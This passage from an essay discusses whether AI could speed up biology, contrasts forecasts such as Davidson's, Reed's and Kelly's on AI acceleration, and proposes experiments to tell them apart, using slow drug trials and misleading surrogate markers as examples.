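Some experiments are slow because the outcome they study takes years to occur, and better reasoning can't speed that up. To learn whether a drug taken from the age of 30 helps people live past 90, researchers must wait 60 years unless they can measure something sooner that predicts survival.

Researchers have several possible substitutes for a lifelong human trial of a drug meant to extend life. They can test the drug in mice, which live for only two or three years, but a drug that lengthens their lives may not do the same for people. A trial in 80-year-olds, of whom about one in twenty dies each year, could show within a few years whether the drug affects survival, though not the effect of taking it for life. Researchers can also estimate a person's biological age from chemical marks on DNA and see whether the drug changes those marks.

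A substitute measurement can badly mislead. After a heart attack, patients with frequent irregular heartbeats are more likely to die, so doctors used to prescribe drugs that suppressed those beats. Two of these drugs suppressed the beats but made death more likely. In a trial published in 1991, 63 of 755 patients taking them died, compared with 26 of 743 taking a placebo.

Stored blood samples from people whom researchers have followed for decades can quickly show whether a marker predicts a long life. They cannot show that changing the marker lengthens life, because a correlation does not show what happens when someone intervenes. Researchers need at least some trials that change the marker with a treatment and record who lives longer. A better reasoner could choose a more promising marker and need fewer such trials. If it understood the mechanism well enough, it might trust the marker before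 all the results were in. But doctors in the 1980s also thought they understood why suppressing irregular heartbeats would help, and a trial then found that some of the drugs they used for this increased deaths.

### What would favour each side?

The forecasts are easier to compare when one sets out what each is about:

| Forecast | Starting point | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Davidson | The software intelligence explosion has ended | Most work in competitive industries automated within a year |
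| Reed | AI systems are taking over AI research | Problems with data stretch the acceleration by several years |
| Amodei | AI is smarter than Nobel Prize winners in most fields | 50–100 years of progress in biology within 5–10 years |
| Narayanan and Kapoor | AI keeps improving quickly | Decades before it transforms most fields |
| Kelly | A superhuman AI appears | Many generations of experiments on living things before anyone defeats ageing |

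Some of these could be true together. For example, an AI system might learn accountancy in months but still need decades to find out which drugs slow ageing.

The strongest support for Davidson's view would be an algorithm developed entirely on digital tasks that then learned a physical job with about as much practice as an apprentice needs. Reed's view would be supported if developers still had to build a separate practice environment for each skill, or if test scores kept rising while users accepted no more of the systems' work. Self-driving companies could provide similar evidence by publishing how much local driving their cars need before they are ready for each new city. If that amount fell steeply from one city to the next, it would suggest that what the cars learn carries over.

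Another test would separate the effects of better algorithms from those of better data. Reed cites researchers who attribute most of the recent gains in efficiency to data, and Davidson accepts that data may explain a large part of them. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* proposes that developers train old algorithms on new data and new algorithms on old data. If the new algorithms did nearly as well on the old data as on the new, it would be more plausible that AI systems could keep improving inside a data centre.

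For discovery, AI developers could use the test already proposed for new physical theories and publish predictions of drug trial results in advance. If an AI system could reliably predict which drugs would fail, including new kinds of drug as well as variations on old ones, then existing data would contain much more of the answer than Kelly supposed. If its predictions improved only after researchers had run more trials of the same kind, then the lack of trial data would be limiting it.
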